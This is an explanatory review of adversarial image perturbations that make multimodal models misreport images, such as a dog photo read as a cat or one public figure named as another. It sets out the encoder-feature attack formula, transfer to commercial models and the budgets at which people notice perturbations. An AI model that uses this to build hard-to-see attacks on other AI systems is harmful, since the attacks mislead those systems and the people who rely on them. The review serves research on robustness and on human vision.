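# Adversarial image perturbations of multimodal models compared with human vision

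## What it means for a perturbation to be invisible, and what it means for it to fool

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixels, computed to make a machine-learning model misread the image. Researchers first studied the effect in image classifiers, which give a picture one label from a fixed list, but it also occurs in multimodal models, which take an image and a text question and produce a text answer. People usually still see in the altered image what they saw in the original. Much of the literature treats two separate questions as one: whether people can see the change at all, and whether the change contains anything that human vision would use to recognise an object.

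Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) give a typical case in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*. They altered a photograph of a dog on sunlit stone steps so that Qwen3-VL, a multimodal model from Alibaba, would report a cat. They used a second photograph, of a cat, as the target, and changed no pixel value by more than 1.6 per cent of its range. In separate conversations, the model named a cat as the main object, confirmed that the image contained a cat and denied that it contained a dog. Its longer description combined the two photographs, with the tabby cat from the target lying on the stone steps from the original.

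The study involved no human subjects, but it is safe to infer that people would still name the animal correctly. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) found that people made few errors in classifying images with changes up to four times as large. Nobody measured whether people could see that the dog photograph had been altered.

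### How the attack works

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers between 0 and 255 for the intensity of red, green and blue. The attacker's budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed to any of these numbers. A budget of 4/255 allows each number to rise or fall by up to 4, and a budget of 1/255 by at most 1. Some papers write these budgets as 4 and 1.

The budget ε limits how much each pixel value can change, but not the pattern those changes form. Two perturbations with the same ε can therefore look quite different, one a fine grain and the other a broad smudge. Visibility also depends on the underlying image. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) remark in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that a small ε can have a larger perceptual effect in dark regions. So ε is at best a rough guide to what a viewer will notice.

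A multimodal model first passes the image through a vision encoder, which cuts it into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called its features. In Qwen3-VL, another component then merges each two-by-two block of neighbouring patches into one visual token, which has the same format as the tokens the language model uses for text. The language model processes these visual tokens along with the question and has no other access to the image. An attacker who shifts the visual tokens far enough therefore changes the basis of every later answer without altering the language model. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar compared this with optimising the pixels for the answer to one particular question. The single-question method did well on that question, but when they asked for a free description, the model tended to describe the original object.

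Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, state the attack on the encoder compactly:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{x} \sum_{f \in E} \mathrm{Sim}\big(f(x),\, f(x_{\text{target}})\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x - x_{\text{source}} \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here x_source is the original photograph (the dog), x_target is an image of what the model should report (the cat), and x is a candidate altered image. Each f is a vision encoder, f(x) is the features it computes from x, and E is the set of encoders the attacker uses. Sim is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction. The double bars with the infinity sign denote the largest change to any single pixel value. The attack looks for the image within ε of the dog photograph whose features are closest to those of the cat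 photograph. Only the limit ε relates to human vision, and it does so very indirectly.

If E contains the encoder of the model under test, as with the dog photograph, the attack is white-box, meaning that the attacker has full access to the model and can compute how each pixel affects its features. If E contains other encoders instead, success depends on transfer, meaning that the perturbation also works on a model it was not optimised on. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues optimised their images on several public versions of CLIP, an encoder trained to give matching pictures and captions similar features, then submitted them to commercial models such as GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, whose internals they did not know. They mostly used a budget of 8/255, but went up to 32/255 for medicine boxes, where the models could read the printed name.

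Perturbation budgets for white-box attacks and for attacks on unknown models are not directly comparable. A white-box budget is the perturbation size needed to change how one model interprets an image. A perturbation that has to work on unknown models must be more general, which usually requires a larger budget.

Attacks also differ in what counts as success. A targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong answer, as in the formula. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, and pushes the features away from those of the original without aiming at a particular target. Untargeted attacks are easier. When Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues perturbed photographs of ten public figures so that models would mistake one for another, four models failed to name the right person in 84 to 96 per cent of cases but named the intended one in only 22 to 54 per cent. Targeted attacks are more informative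 for a comparison with people, because an untargeted success may only mean that the perturbation destroyed information, which heavy blur would also do. A perturbation that pushes an answer towards "cat" has to carry some information about cats, at least for the system that gives the answer.

### Detecting a change and naming an object

Researchers can measure two things in human observers. The first is detection, or whether they can tell that an image has been altered. An experimenter might show them the original and the altered version and ask which is which. Observers who cannot tell will be right about half the time, and the change is visible if they reliably do better. The result holds for the screen, viewing distance and exposure time used in the experiment, and may not hold for others.

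In a categorisation task, people judge what an image shows. The interesting result here is human bias, a shift in their judgements towards the class that the perturbation was built to suggest. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues call this transfer to humans, but "transfer" suggests a closer parallel with models than their data support. Their participants' choices shifted, while a successful attack on a model generally replaces its answer.

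Psychologists who study priming, the effect of a briefly shown first stimulus on the response to a second, also distinguish between seeing a stimulus and being affected by it. *Dos and don'ts in response priming research* calls a task a direct measure when participants have to detect or identify the first stimulus, and contrasts this with that stimulus's effect on how fast they respond. Researchers who study adversarial attacks are often less careful about the distinction. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, and Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar both describe adversarial perturbations as imperceptible to humans. But Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues concede that even at 4/255 or 8/255, attacks on CLIP tend to leave perceptible features, and that attentive users could catch some of them.

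Correct naming does not show that a perturbation is invisible, although it is the usual informal argument for invisibility. A scratched photograph of a dog is still plainly a photograph of a dog. In a study by Veerabadran and colleagues, participants rarely misnamed the object even at ε = 16, yet in a control experiment adversarial images looked more distorted than images carrying a mirrored copy of the same perturbation. People cannot rank two pictures by distortion unless they see some of it. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues relied on the same difference between noticing a perturbation and misnaming the object when they chose ε = 32, which is large enough for people to notice on the screen and small enough that someone with unlimited time would still give the original label. They also point out that adversarial examples need not be imperceptible, because they are defined by the mistake they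 cause.

### Four possible outcomes

People may or may not see a perturbation, and it may or may not bias their judgement. All four combinations are possible, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues give an example of a perturbation that is *seen and biasing*. They showed 38 people photographs for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random black-and-white patterns. Participants had to choose between two classes. In one condition, the picture belonged to neither class (it might show an aeroplane), and the researchers had perturbed it towards one of them with ε = 40. Participants chose that class more often than chance in all three pairs tested: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, broccoli and cabbage. The perturbations were noticeable on the screen, although the study did not test whether people noticed them in 63 milliseconds. Veerabadran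 and colleagues partly address this limitation, because they found bias at ε = 16 with no time limit.

The same 2018 experiment included a control, a perturbation that is *seen but hardly biasing*, which showed that visible disturbance alone accounts for little of the effect. The researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. This left its statistics almost unchanged, but its details no longer lined up with the object. People made fewer errors than with the upright version, clearly so for pets and vegetables but only marginally for spiders and snakes. Two neural networks not used to build the perturbations changed their answers on fewer than 1.5 per cent of the images with flipped perturbations.

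The *unseen and biasing* combination is the most interesting, but the evidence for it is the least secure. Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two versions of one picture, perturbed towards different classes, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. At ε = 2, people chose the version the perturbation favoured on 52 per cent of trials, against 50 per cent for guessing. A network not used to build the images did so on 85.3 per cent. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that participants typically felt their choice was arbitrary. But people can score above chance on faint differences while believing they see none, so without a detection test, ε = 2 is only a candidate for this combination.

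Firmer examples come from outside this field. *Comparing unconscious processing during continuous flash suppression and meta-contrast masking* reports that arrows made invisible by a surrounding shape shown just afterwards still influenced participants' responses. Arrows hidden by continuous flash suppression, in which changing patterns shown to one eye suppress what the other eye receives, had no such influence. The way a stimulus is made invisible therefore seems to affect whether it can still influence responses.

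The most famous picture in the field, a panda that a classifier labelled a gibbon, is a trivial example of *unseen and not biasing*. According to Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, the perturbation was smaller than one step of the 0 to 255 scale, so an ordinary 8-bit image file cannot store it. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, notes that an 8-bit display cannot show such perturbations either. A viewer at such a screen therefore sees the original panda, while the model receives the perturbed image.

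### Masking and crowding

Vision scientists have three terms for ways in which one thing stops people from seeing or recognising another, and all three bear on perturbations.

Pattern masking occurs when one pattern raises the contrast people need to detect another in the same place. *Phase-dependent asymmetry of pattern masking in natural images* (Zhang, Seemiller and Geisler, 2023) describes how this threshold rises with the brightness and contrast of a photographic background and with the background's similarity to the pattern. A perturbation should therefore be harder to find in gravel than in a clear sky of the same brightness.

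In backward masking, a second image shown just after a brief first one interrupts the processing of the first. In *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, correct answers fell from about 88 per cent when the mask followed a photograph after 600 milliseconds to about 79 per cent when it followed after 17 milliseconds. The 2018 experiment used random patterns as masks for this purpose.

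Crowding is a failure to identify an object, mostly away from the centre of gaze, because other objects are close to it. A single letter "r" to one side is easy to read alone but very hard to read between other letters. Crowding impairs categorisation but not detection, since people detect the letter's presence just as well as before, as *On the contrast dependence of crowding* stresses.

In pattern masking, the photograph makes the perturbation hard to see. Some machine-learning papers use "masking" for an unrelated effect, in which the perturbation obscures the object in the photograph. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) applies the term to perturbations that resemble a negative of the object. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and colleagues, 2023) adopts this usage. For example, adding a faint inverted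 shark to a photograph of a shark lowers the contrast of the features that identify it. The paper distinguishes this from a "generation effect", in which the perturbation adds features of another class.

### Two explanations of why attacks succeed

The model may report a cat where people see a dog because people miss signals they would otherwise use. Firestone argues this using a distinction from cognitive science between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it shows under the limits it works with. A model gets the exact numbers in the file, while a person gets light from a screen through an eye that is sharp only near the centre of gaze. If the screen or the eye loses the perturbation, the difference between person and model is little evidence of how either recognises cats.

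The other explanation is that models respond to signals that people do not use, even when people can see them clearly. In one well-known version, networks learn features that predict the right label in their training data but mean little to people.

If people were only failing to see the signal, making the perturbation strong enough to see should move their judgements towards the target class. If they have no use for the signal, they should easily detect the stronger perturbation, but their judgements should stay the same or become less accurate without favouring any particular class. The panda example supports the second explanation, because its perturbation shows people no meaningful structure even when it is magnified until they can see it.

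Firestone proposes doing the reverse and giving the model a human-like eye. If the first explanation is right, a perturbation that still fools the model should start to look like its target to people as well. If the second is right, attackers should find patterns that survive the eye's blur and still mean nothing to a human viewer. He cites the 2018 experiment as a success for this approach, because its networks had an artificial retina in front of them and the perturbations that fooled them made cats look doglike.

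However, that experiment also optimised each perturbation on ten networks together and used a large ε. The researchers suspected that both the retina and the number of networks mattered, but they checked this only by looking informally at a single cat picture that was already close to a dog. The experiment's result fits the first explanation but does not show that the eye made the difference.

Adversarial images that look strange but are plainly visible are a cleaner test of whether people and machines see alike, because the limits of the eye can't explain a difference between them. The findings conflict. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could anticipate the labels machines give to many such images. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed those results, ran further experiments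 and found that agreement was low and variable, falling to chance for images made by some standard methods.

An explanation between these two is also possible. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that people do register the signal in a perturbation but the rest of the picture outweighs it, whereas in a network the perturbation outweighs the rest. This would explain why their effect appeared when both pictures on the screen showed the same object, since the object could not then decide the choice. It would also mean that it is more useful to ask how much weight people give a signal than whether they use it.

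Transfer between models offers another line of evidence. If perturbations transfer because they contain features that people also use, making them harder for people to see should make them transfer less well. But a perturbation could be well hidden and still transfer if models share signals that people do not use. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues suggest that the perceptible features in their images may partly explain why the attacks transfer so well, though they did not test this.

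## How contrast sensitivity and masking determine visibility

The budget ε limits how far an image's pixel values may change, but people see light from a screen. To predict whether they can see a perturbation, one has to convert pixel values into light, light into contrast, and distances on the screen into angles at the eye. One can then compare the result with the contrast thresholds that vision scientists have measured on plain and textured backgrounds.

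### From pixel values to contrast

A screen does not emit light in proportion to the pixel value. Most digital images follow the sRGB standard, under which a grey pixel with value v emits this fraction of the screen's maximum light, unless it is nearly black:

$$L = \left(\frac{v/255 + 0.055}{1.055}\right)^{2.4}$$

Mid-grey (v = 128) therefore has only about 22 per cent of the maximum luminance. Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared vision models with people in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, assuming a screen with a peak luminance of 400 candelas per square metre. On that screen, mid-grey has a luminance of about 86 candelas per square metre.

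Whether people can see a pattern depends on how much its luminance varies relative to the average. The standard test pattern in vision science is a grating, a row of light and dark stripes that shade smoothly into each other. Its Michelson contrast is

$$C = \frac{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} + L_{\min}}$$

Suppose a perturbation with a budget of 8/255 adds a grating to a mid-grey patch. The pixel values run from 120 to 136, and the luminance from 18.78 to 24.62 per cent of the maximum. The contrast is the difference between these luminances divided by their sum, 5.84/43.40, or about 13.5 per cent. For small budgets on mid-grey, each 1/255 of budget adds about 1.7 percentage points of contrast.

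The same budget produces more contrast on a dark background than on a bright one. With ε = 8/255, a grating has a contrast of about 34 per cent around a pixel value of 40 and about 8 per cent around 220. This fits the remark by Elsayed and colleagues about dark regions. People's lower sensitivity to contrast in dim light reduces the effect, as does room light reflecting off the screen, which lowers contrast most in dark areas.

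### From pixels to cycles per degree

The width of the stripes matters too, and the relevant width is the angle they cover at the eye. One degree of visual angle is about one centimetre seen from 57 centimetres away. Vision scientists describe the fineness of a grating by its spatial frequency, the number of cycles (one light and one dark stripe) in each degree. For an image on a screen,

$$\text{cycles per degree} = \frac{\text{pixels per degree}}{\text{pixels per cycle}}$$

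The number of pixels per degree depends on the screen and the viewer's distance. A desktop monitor with 38 pixels per centimetre, seen from 60 centimetres, shows about 40 pixels per degree. Cai and colleagues used 60, which they describe as typical of modern monitors. At 60 pixels per degree, stripes that repeat every 15 pixels have a frequency of 4 cycles per degree, and the finest stripes a pixel grid can hold, which repeat every two pixels, have a frequency of 30.

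### Thresholds on a plain background

To find a contrast threshold, an experimenter shows an observer two brief displays, one blank and one with a faint grating, and asks which had the grating. A computer lowers the contrast after a run of correct answers and raises it after a mistake, which concentrates the trials around the contrast where the observer begins to fail. *What Do Contrast Threshold Equivalent Noise Studies Actually Measure?* (Baldwin, Baker and Hess, 2016) defined the threshold as the contrast at which observers were right 76 per cent of the time. The observers knew what the target looked like and where it would appear, and they heard after each trial whether they had been right. Thresholds measured this way are close to the best that people can do, and someone glancing at a photograph will usually do worse.

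Repeating the measurement with gratings of different frequencies gives the contrast sensitivity function (CSF), which plots sensitivity, the inverse of the threshold, against spatial frequency. Cai and colleagues put the peak between 2 and 4 cycles per degree, depending on luminance and other conditions. According to *Beauty and the beholder*, the average observer's peak is near 4, and individual peaks range from 2 to 6.

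Sensitivity falls at low frequencies because of lateral inhibition, in which neighbouring cells in the visual system suppress each other. When these cells all receive nearly the same light, their responses largely cancel out, so people have trouble seeing very gradual changes. Cai and colleagues note that this makes vision less dependent on how a scene is lit. At high frequencies, the eye's optics blur the stripes together, but it is less clear how much of the decline this explains. In *castleCSF*, Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues (2024) write that optics can explain all of it when people look straight at gratings with a fixed number of stripes. But when Baldwin and colleagues compared small patches at 0.5 and 6 cycles per degree, optical blur accounted for only a small part of the difference in sensitivity for four of their five observers. They attribute the rest to neural processing.

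The model of Ashraf and colleagues, castleCSF, is a single set of equations fitted to 18 sets of measurements. It predicts sensitivity from the pattern's spatial frequency, flicker rate, size, colour and distance from the centre of gaze, and from the background's luminance and colour. It splits the pattern into a light–dark, a red–green and a yellow–violet signal, with contrasts C and separate sensitivities S. The pattern reaches threshold when

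$$(S_{\text{light}} C_{\text{light}})^2 + (S_{\text{red}} C_{\text{red}})^2 + (S_{\text{yellow}} C_{\text{yellow}})^2 = 1$$

Colour also affects visibility, because a perturbation can change red, green and blue independently. Sensitivity to pure colour differences does not drop at low spatial frequencies the way sensitivity to brightness differences does, but it disappears much sooner at high ones. Ashraf and colleagues cite an estimate that people can see red–green stripes of equal brightness only up to about 12 cycles per degree. People therefore see coloured speckle at the scale of single pixels mainly through the brightness differences that come with it.

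The model's average error is 3.59 decibels, a factor of about 1.5, which is roughly how much observers differ from one another. A quick look at a chart is not a safe substitute for such measurements. A popular textbook figure shows a grating that becomes finer from left to right and fainter from bottom to top. In *The Curve Visible on the Campbell-Robson Chart*, Tardif, Watson and colleagues (2021) tested 170 people and found that the edge of the visible stripes does not trace the viewer's own CSF, contrary to the usual claim.

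The table compares gratings on mid-grey with two thresholds, 0.5 per cent at 4 cycles per degree and 20 per cent at 30. Both are round figures assumed for a large, steady grating on a bright screen, not outputs of castleCSF. A value above 1 means the grating is above threshold.

| Budget ε | Michelson contrast | Contrast ÷ threshold at 4 cycles per degree | Contrast ÷ threshold at 30 cycles per degree |
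|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1.7% | 3.4 | 0.08 |
| 2/255 | 3.4% | 6.8 | 0.17 |
| 4/255 | 6.8% | 13.5 | 0.34 |
| 8/255 | 13.5% | 27 | 0.67 |
| 16/255 | 26.5% | 53 | 1.3 |

At 4 cycles per degree, the human threshold would correspond to a budget of only 0.3/255, so the smallest change that an 8-bit file can hold, 1/255, is more than three times the threshold. This is why smooth skies in 8-bit images sometimes show visible bands. Cai and colleagues had to modify the models they tested to accept finer values, because the steps in 8-bit images are often larger than human thresholds. Baldwin and colleagues used display hardware with 14 bits of contrast resolution.

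At 30 cycles per degree, the grating stays below threshold until ε reaches about 12/255, or about 6/255 if the true threshold were 10 per cent. The exact budget at which fine stripes become visible is therefore uncertain, but it is clearly much larger than the budget for coarse stripes. A budget of 8/255 could hide the finest stripes and leave the coarser ones obvious.

### How texture raises the threshold

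Most parts of a photograph contain more pattern than a plain grey test card. To measure how pattern masks a faint target, experimenters show two displays that both contain a second pattern, the mask, and add the target to only one. In Huang and Chen (2016), *Contrast Gain Control in Plaid Pattern Detection*, seven observers did this task with spiral stripes, at mask contrasts from zero to 40 per cent. When the mask and target were the same pattern, the detection threshold first fell and then rose as mask contrast increased.

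This fall in threshold means that a faint mask makes the target easier to detect, and the effect is greatest when the mask is itself barely detectable. Baldwin and colleagues found that the best mask cut the threshold to a little over a third of its original value at 0.5 cycles per degree, and to just under half at 6. Beyond this dip, the threshold rises roughly as a power of the mask's contrast. *A Brücke–Bartley effect for contrast* gives the exponent as 0.6 or 0.7 in all but one of the studies it considers, and the averages in Baldwin and colleagues were 0.66 and 0.61. With an exponent of 0.6, doubling the mask's contrast raises the threshold by about half.

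A mask works best when it resembles the target. Huang and Chen found that a mask with stripes at right angles to the target's produced no dip and raised the threshold less. For *Neural correlates of perceptual similarity masking in primate V1*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained two macaque monkeys to detect a small striped target on a striped background. The monkeys did worst when the two sets of stripes had the same orientation, an effect the researchers call the foundation of camouflage.

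Spatial frequency matters for a similar reason. Each cell in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process what the eyes see, responds to a limited range of frequencies and orientations. *The spatial area of the normalization pool in early visual processing* (Hassan, Wichmann and colleagues, 2026) cites a typical frequency range of about 1.4 octaves, where an octave is a doubling of frequency. A cell that prefers 4 cycles per degree would respond mainly between about 2.5 and 6.5. Coarse variation in a photograph, such as the shading of a wall, should therefore do little to hide fine speckle.

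Random noise can also act as a mask. Unlike a fixed pattern, which is the same in both displays, noise also makes the task harder by changing from one display to the other, so it can look like the target by chance. Baldwin and colleagues isolated this effect by randomly varying the mask's contrast between displays. At high noise levels, the threshold rose in direct proportion to the size of the random variation.

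Texture in a photograph can mask a perturbation somewhat like a fixed pattern or like noise. A viewer who can compare the perturbed image with the original sees the same texture in both, as with a fixed pattern. Without the original, the viewer cannot know which speckles belong to the scene, so the texture works more like noise. Winkler and Süsstrunk, in *Visibility of Noise in Natural Images*, likewise place natural images between regular patterns and unfamiliar noise.

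Grain from a camera sensor should help to hide a perturbation too. In VIPLab's *Masking of Gaussian Noise in Color Images* (2025), people made more than 10,000 judgements about which of two noisy colour patches was noisier. The more noise the patches already had, the larger the difference people needed to tell which was noisier. Low levels of noise were harder to notice in brighter patches, but higher levels were easiest to notice at medium brightness.

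### Divisive normalisation

In *Contrast masking in human vision* (1980), Gordon Legge and John Foley explained the masking curve by a response that grows steeply at low contrast and more slowly at high contrast. In 1994 Foley revised the model so that activity in other parts of the visual system suppresses the response. Vision scientists now call this divisive normalisation. In its general form, the response of a cell, or of a group of similar cells, is

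$$R = \frac{E^{\,p}}{z + \sum_k w_k E_k^{\,q}}$$

Here E is the cell's own excitation, which depends on how well the image matches the pattern that excites it most. The sum is over a set of cells called the normalisation pool, which usually includes the cell itself, and w_k is the weight on cell k's excitation E_k. The constant z prevents division by zero and determines how much contrast is needed for the suppression to matter.

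If target and mask are the same pattern, all the excitations grow in proportion to the total contrast c. The formula then reduces to the one that Baldwin and colleagues fitted to their data, with p = 2.4 and q = 2:

$$f(c) = \frac{c^{2.4}}{z + c^2}$$

An observer has to tell the mask alone, with contrast m, from the mask plus a target of contrast t. The responses also vary at random from moment to moment, by an amount σ. The target reaches threshold when it changes the average response by as much as this random variation:

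$$f(m+t) - f(m) = \sigma$$

The threshold therefore depends on how steeply f rises at the mask's contrast. At very low contrast, c² is negligible beside z, and the response grows as c to the power 2.4. This curve is almost flat at first and then steepens, so a low-contrast target has little effect on its own. A faint mask raises the total contrast to where the curve is steeper, so the target needs less contrast to be detected, which produces the dip.

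At high contrast, z is negligible and the response grows only as c to the power 0.4. The slope is then 0.4 times c to the power −0.6, and dividing σ by this slope gives

$$t \approx 2.5\,\sigma\, m^{0.6}$$

This is the power-law rise, with an exponent at the lower end of the measured range. *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function* explains that the response needs both parts because no single power function can produce both the dip and the rise if the random variation is constant.

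With contrast in per cent, the illustrative constants z = 1 and σ = 0.15 give the threshold of 0.5 per cent assumed earlier for a plain background. They give a threshold of about 0.22 per cent with a mask of 0.5 per cent, 0.9 per cent with a mask of 5 per cent and 2.3 per cent with a mask of 20 per cent.

The same calculation shows that detection declines gradually below the threshold. At half the threshold contrast on a plain background, the observer would still be right on about 56 per cent of trials. Over enough trials, an experimenter could distinguish this from guessing.

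The formula also accounts for the weaker effect of a mask at right angles to the target. Such a mask hardly excites the cells that respond to the target, so it adds little to the top of the fraction and produces no dip. But it excites other cells in the pool, which adds to the bottom and weakens the response. Researchers long assumed that cells of all orientations contribute equally to the pool. In *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex*, Burg, Cadena and colleagues (2021) estimated the weights from the responses of 166 V1 cells in two monkeys viewing natural images. Cells had more weight when their preferred orientation was similar to that of the cell being normalised. A model with these weights predicted the responses better than one with equal weights, but less well than a three-layer neural network, so normalisation does not fully explain how V1 responds to photographs.

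Normalisation also seems to take time. When Chen and colleagues recorded from the monkeys' V1, the target at first produced the strongest extra response on a background of the same orientation, where the monkeys found it hardest to detect. The order reversed roughly 100 to 130 milliseconds after the image appeared. A model in which suppression arrives later than excitation reproduced this pattern.

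Hassan and colleagues measured how far the pool extends across the image. Seven people looked for a small striped target on a striped mask of varying size. When the target was 5 or 10 degrees from the centre of gaze, enlarging the mask raised the threshold only up to a certain size. A pool with a standard deviation of 0.65 cycles fitted these results at every frequency tested. At 4 cycles per degree, most of the suppression would come from within about a third of a degree of the target, or 20 pixels on a screen with 60 pixels per degree. Texture in one part of a photograph should therefore do little to hide a perturbation elsewhere.

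At the centre of gaze, however, the size of the mask made no difference, and Hassan and colleagues do not know why. Masking still occurred there, but raising the mask's contrast from 15 to 40 per cent increased thresholds only 1.4-fold, which corresponds to an exponent of about a third. An exponent of 0.6 would predict a 1.8-fold increase.

### A grating hidden by texture

A common shortcut for estimating masking ignores the dip and starts the power-law rise at the plain-background threshold t₀:

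$$t = t_0 \left(\frac{m}{t_0}\right)^{s}$$

This example assumes a threshold of 0.5 per cent on a plain background, a mask of 20 per cent contrast with the same frequency and orientation as the target, and an exponent s of 0.7. The mask's contrast is 40 times the threshold, and 40 to the power 0.7 is about 13.2, so the threshold rises by that factor to about 6.6 per cent. With an exponent of 0.6, it would rise to 4.6 per cent. The normalisation formula gave only 2.3 per cent for the same mask, because its curve begins to rise from the bottom of the dip.

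So the mask raises the threshold by a factor of between 5 and 13. On mid-grey, the masked threshold corresponds to a budget between about 1.4/255 and 3.9/255, compared with 0.3/255 without the mask. On any of these estimates, a masked grating would be below threshold at 1/255 and clearly above it at 8/255. Whether it would be visible at 2/255 depends on which estimate is right.

### Consequences for adversarial perturbations

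In a bright sky with pixel values around 200, a grating at 1/255 has a contrast of about 1.1 per cent, twice the assumed threshold at 4 cycles per degree. In foliage with strong contrast at that frequency, the same grating could be well below threshold. Real leaves point in many directions, so they would mask the grating less than a second, matching grating would.

Winkler and Süsstrunk's experiment supports this with real photographs. They added patches of random noise to greyscale images and asked 13 people which of two versions contained it. The noise was easiest to see on a uniform grey image, and every photograph raised the detection threshold. Observers said they looked for spots where the noise was easiest to find, so the researchers measured the variation in pixel values within small squares and took the lowest value from the central area. For unfiltered noise, this minimum correlated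 with the threshold at about 0.95. An image's average texture is thus a poor guide to whether people will see a perturbation, because they may detect it in a single smooth area.

**Fine noise and coarse structure.** Winkler and Süsstrunk also compared noise in two frequency bands. Observers needed more energy to detect noise between 10 and 20 cycles per degree than noise between 5 and 10, as the CSF predicts. Texture masked the finer noise less strongly, with a masking exponent of 0.46 compared with 0.69 for the coarser noise, but the finer noise was still harder to see.

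Random speckle is also harder to see than a grating because it spreads its energy over many frequencies. If every pixel moves up or down by 8 at random, on mid-grey at 60 pixels per degree, only about 2 per cent of the energy falls in the one-octave band around 4 cycles per degree. The signal's average strength in that band is about a fifth of that of a grating at 4 cycles per degree with the same ε. An attack that produces smooth blotches or recognisable outlines instead concentrates its energy at the frequencies that people see best.

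**Zoom and viewing distance.** Doubling the viewing distance doubles every frequency in cycles per degree, which makes fine detail harder to see. Zooming in lowers the frequencies and makes detail easier to see. At 60 pixels per degree, stripes that repeat every two pixels with ε = 8/255 have a contrast of 13.5 per cent, which is below the assumed threshold of 20 per cent. Enlarging the image fourfold lowers their frequency from 30 to 7.5 cycles per degree but doesn't change their contrast, which is probably many times the threshold at that frequency.

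Moving away can make a very broad perturbation easier to see. At 60 pixels per degree, a smooth variation that repeats every 240 pixels has a frequency of 0.25 cycles per degree. From four times as far away, its frequency is 1 cycle per degree, which is closer to the peak of the CSF. The number of pixels per degree also differs between laboratories. It was 30 in Winkler and Süsstrunk's setup and 128 in that of Hassan and colleagues, so the same image file would have had frequencies about four times as high in the second laboratory.

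**Size.** Larger patterns are easier to detect, because the visual system combines signals from different places. In castleCSF, sensitivity depends on the area a of a pattern as

$$S \propto \sqrt{\frac{a}{1 + a/a_c}}$$

where a_c is known as the critical area. For patterns much smaller than this, quadrupling the area doubles sensitivity and so halves the threshold. For much larger ones, extra area makes almost no difference. The critical area shrinks as the stripes become finer, so fine patterns stop benefiting sooner.

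Other models have no such ceiling but give a smaller benefit. One that Baldwin and colleagues discuss raises each detector's response to a power, adds the results and takes the corresponding root. If n equal patches stimulate n detectors and the power is 4, the threshold falls as the fourth root of n, so halving the threshold takes 16 times the area. *Area summation in human vision at and above detection threshold* (Meese and Summers, 2007) plots thresholds against area, with reference lines for both the square-root and the fourth-root relation. Under the fourth-root rule, a perturbation covering a plain image 10 degrees across would have a threshold about a third of that for a patch 1 degree across.

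In photographs, adding up energy over a larger area seems to explain only part of why larger perturbations are easier to see. When Winkler and Süsstrunk spread noise over a wider area, people needed more total noise energy to detect it. If people had simply added up the energy across the image, the total needed would have stayed the same. Winkler and Süsstrunk conclude that people rely on small regions and that much of the additional energy doesn't help them detect the noise. A full-image perturbation is still easier to find than a patch placed in foliage, because it also covers the smoothest parts of the picture, where a careful viewer will look.

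## What people detect when shown adversarial images

The contrast calculation implies that a coarse perturbation at 8/255 should be visible in the smooth areas of a photograph, but it assumes regular stripes and a practised observer. Adversarial perturbations are irregular, and their pattern depends on both the photograph and the model under attack, so researchers have to test how often people notice them. The few who have done so asked different questions and got widely different answers.

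### Single images

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, recruited 330 people online and showed each of them 50 photographs of birds, 224 pixels square. Each set had ten photographs in five versions: the original and four perturbed at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 to fool an image classifier. Participants first saw labelled examples at 8/255 and 1/255, then judged whether each image was perturbed. They recognised more than 80 per cent of the images at 8/255 and a majority at 4/255, but did poorly at 1/255 and 2/255.

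The smaller budgets were enough for the attacks to succeed. In the paper's white-box tests, an ordinarily trained classifier correctly identified 73.7 per cent of the original bird images and 0.15 per cent of those perturbed at 1/255.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports a similar test with images made to fool multimodal models. Its attack, M-Attack-V2, optimises a perturbation on several CLIP encoders and relies on transfer to commercial models such as GPT-6 Astra. Participants saw 25 perturbed and 25 clean photographs in random order and labelled each one. They identified an average of 42 per cent of the perturbed images at 16/255 and 27.4 per cent at 8/255, across ten groups of unstated size. The paper concludes that 58 per cent of the images at 16/255 "pass the human check".

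### Sensitivity and caution

At the same budget of 8/255, one study found a detection rate above 80 per cent and the other found 27 per cent. But we can learn little about what people see from a detection rate alone, because it also depends on how readily they call an image perturbed. Someone who calls every image perturbed will score 100 per cent without seeing any perturbations. People who report a perturbation only when they are certain will miss many that they partly see.

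Signal detection theory separates sensitivity from this kind of caution. It uses the hit rate H, the share of perturbed images that people call perturbed, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of clean images that they call perturbed. Sensitivity is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means that people cannot tell the two kinds of image apart. A d′ of 1 corresponds to about 76 per cent correct when they have to pick the perturbed image out of a pair.

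Participants in the M-Attack-V2 test rarely raised false alarms, which changes the meaning of their low hit rates:

| Budget ε | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Equivalent score when picking from a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 0.88 | 73% |
| 16/255 | 42% | 2% | 1.85 | 90% |

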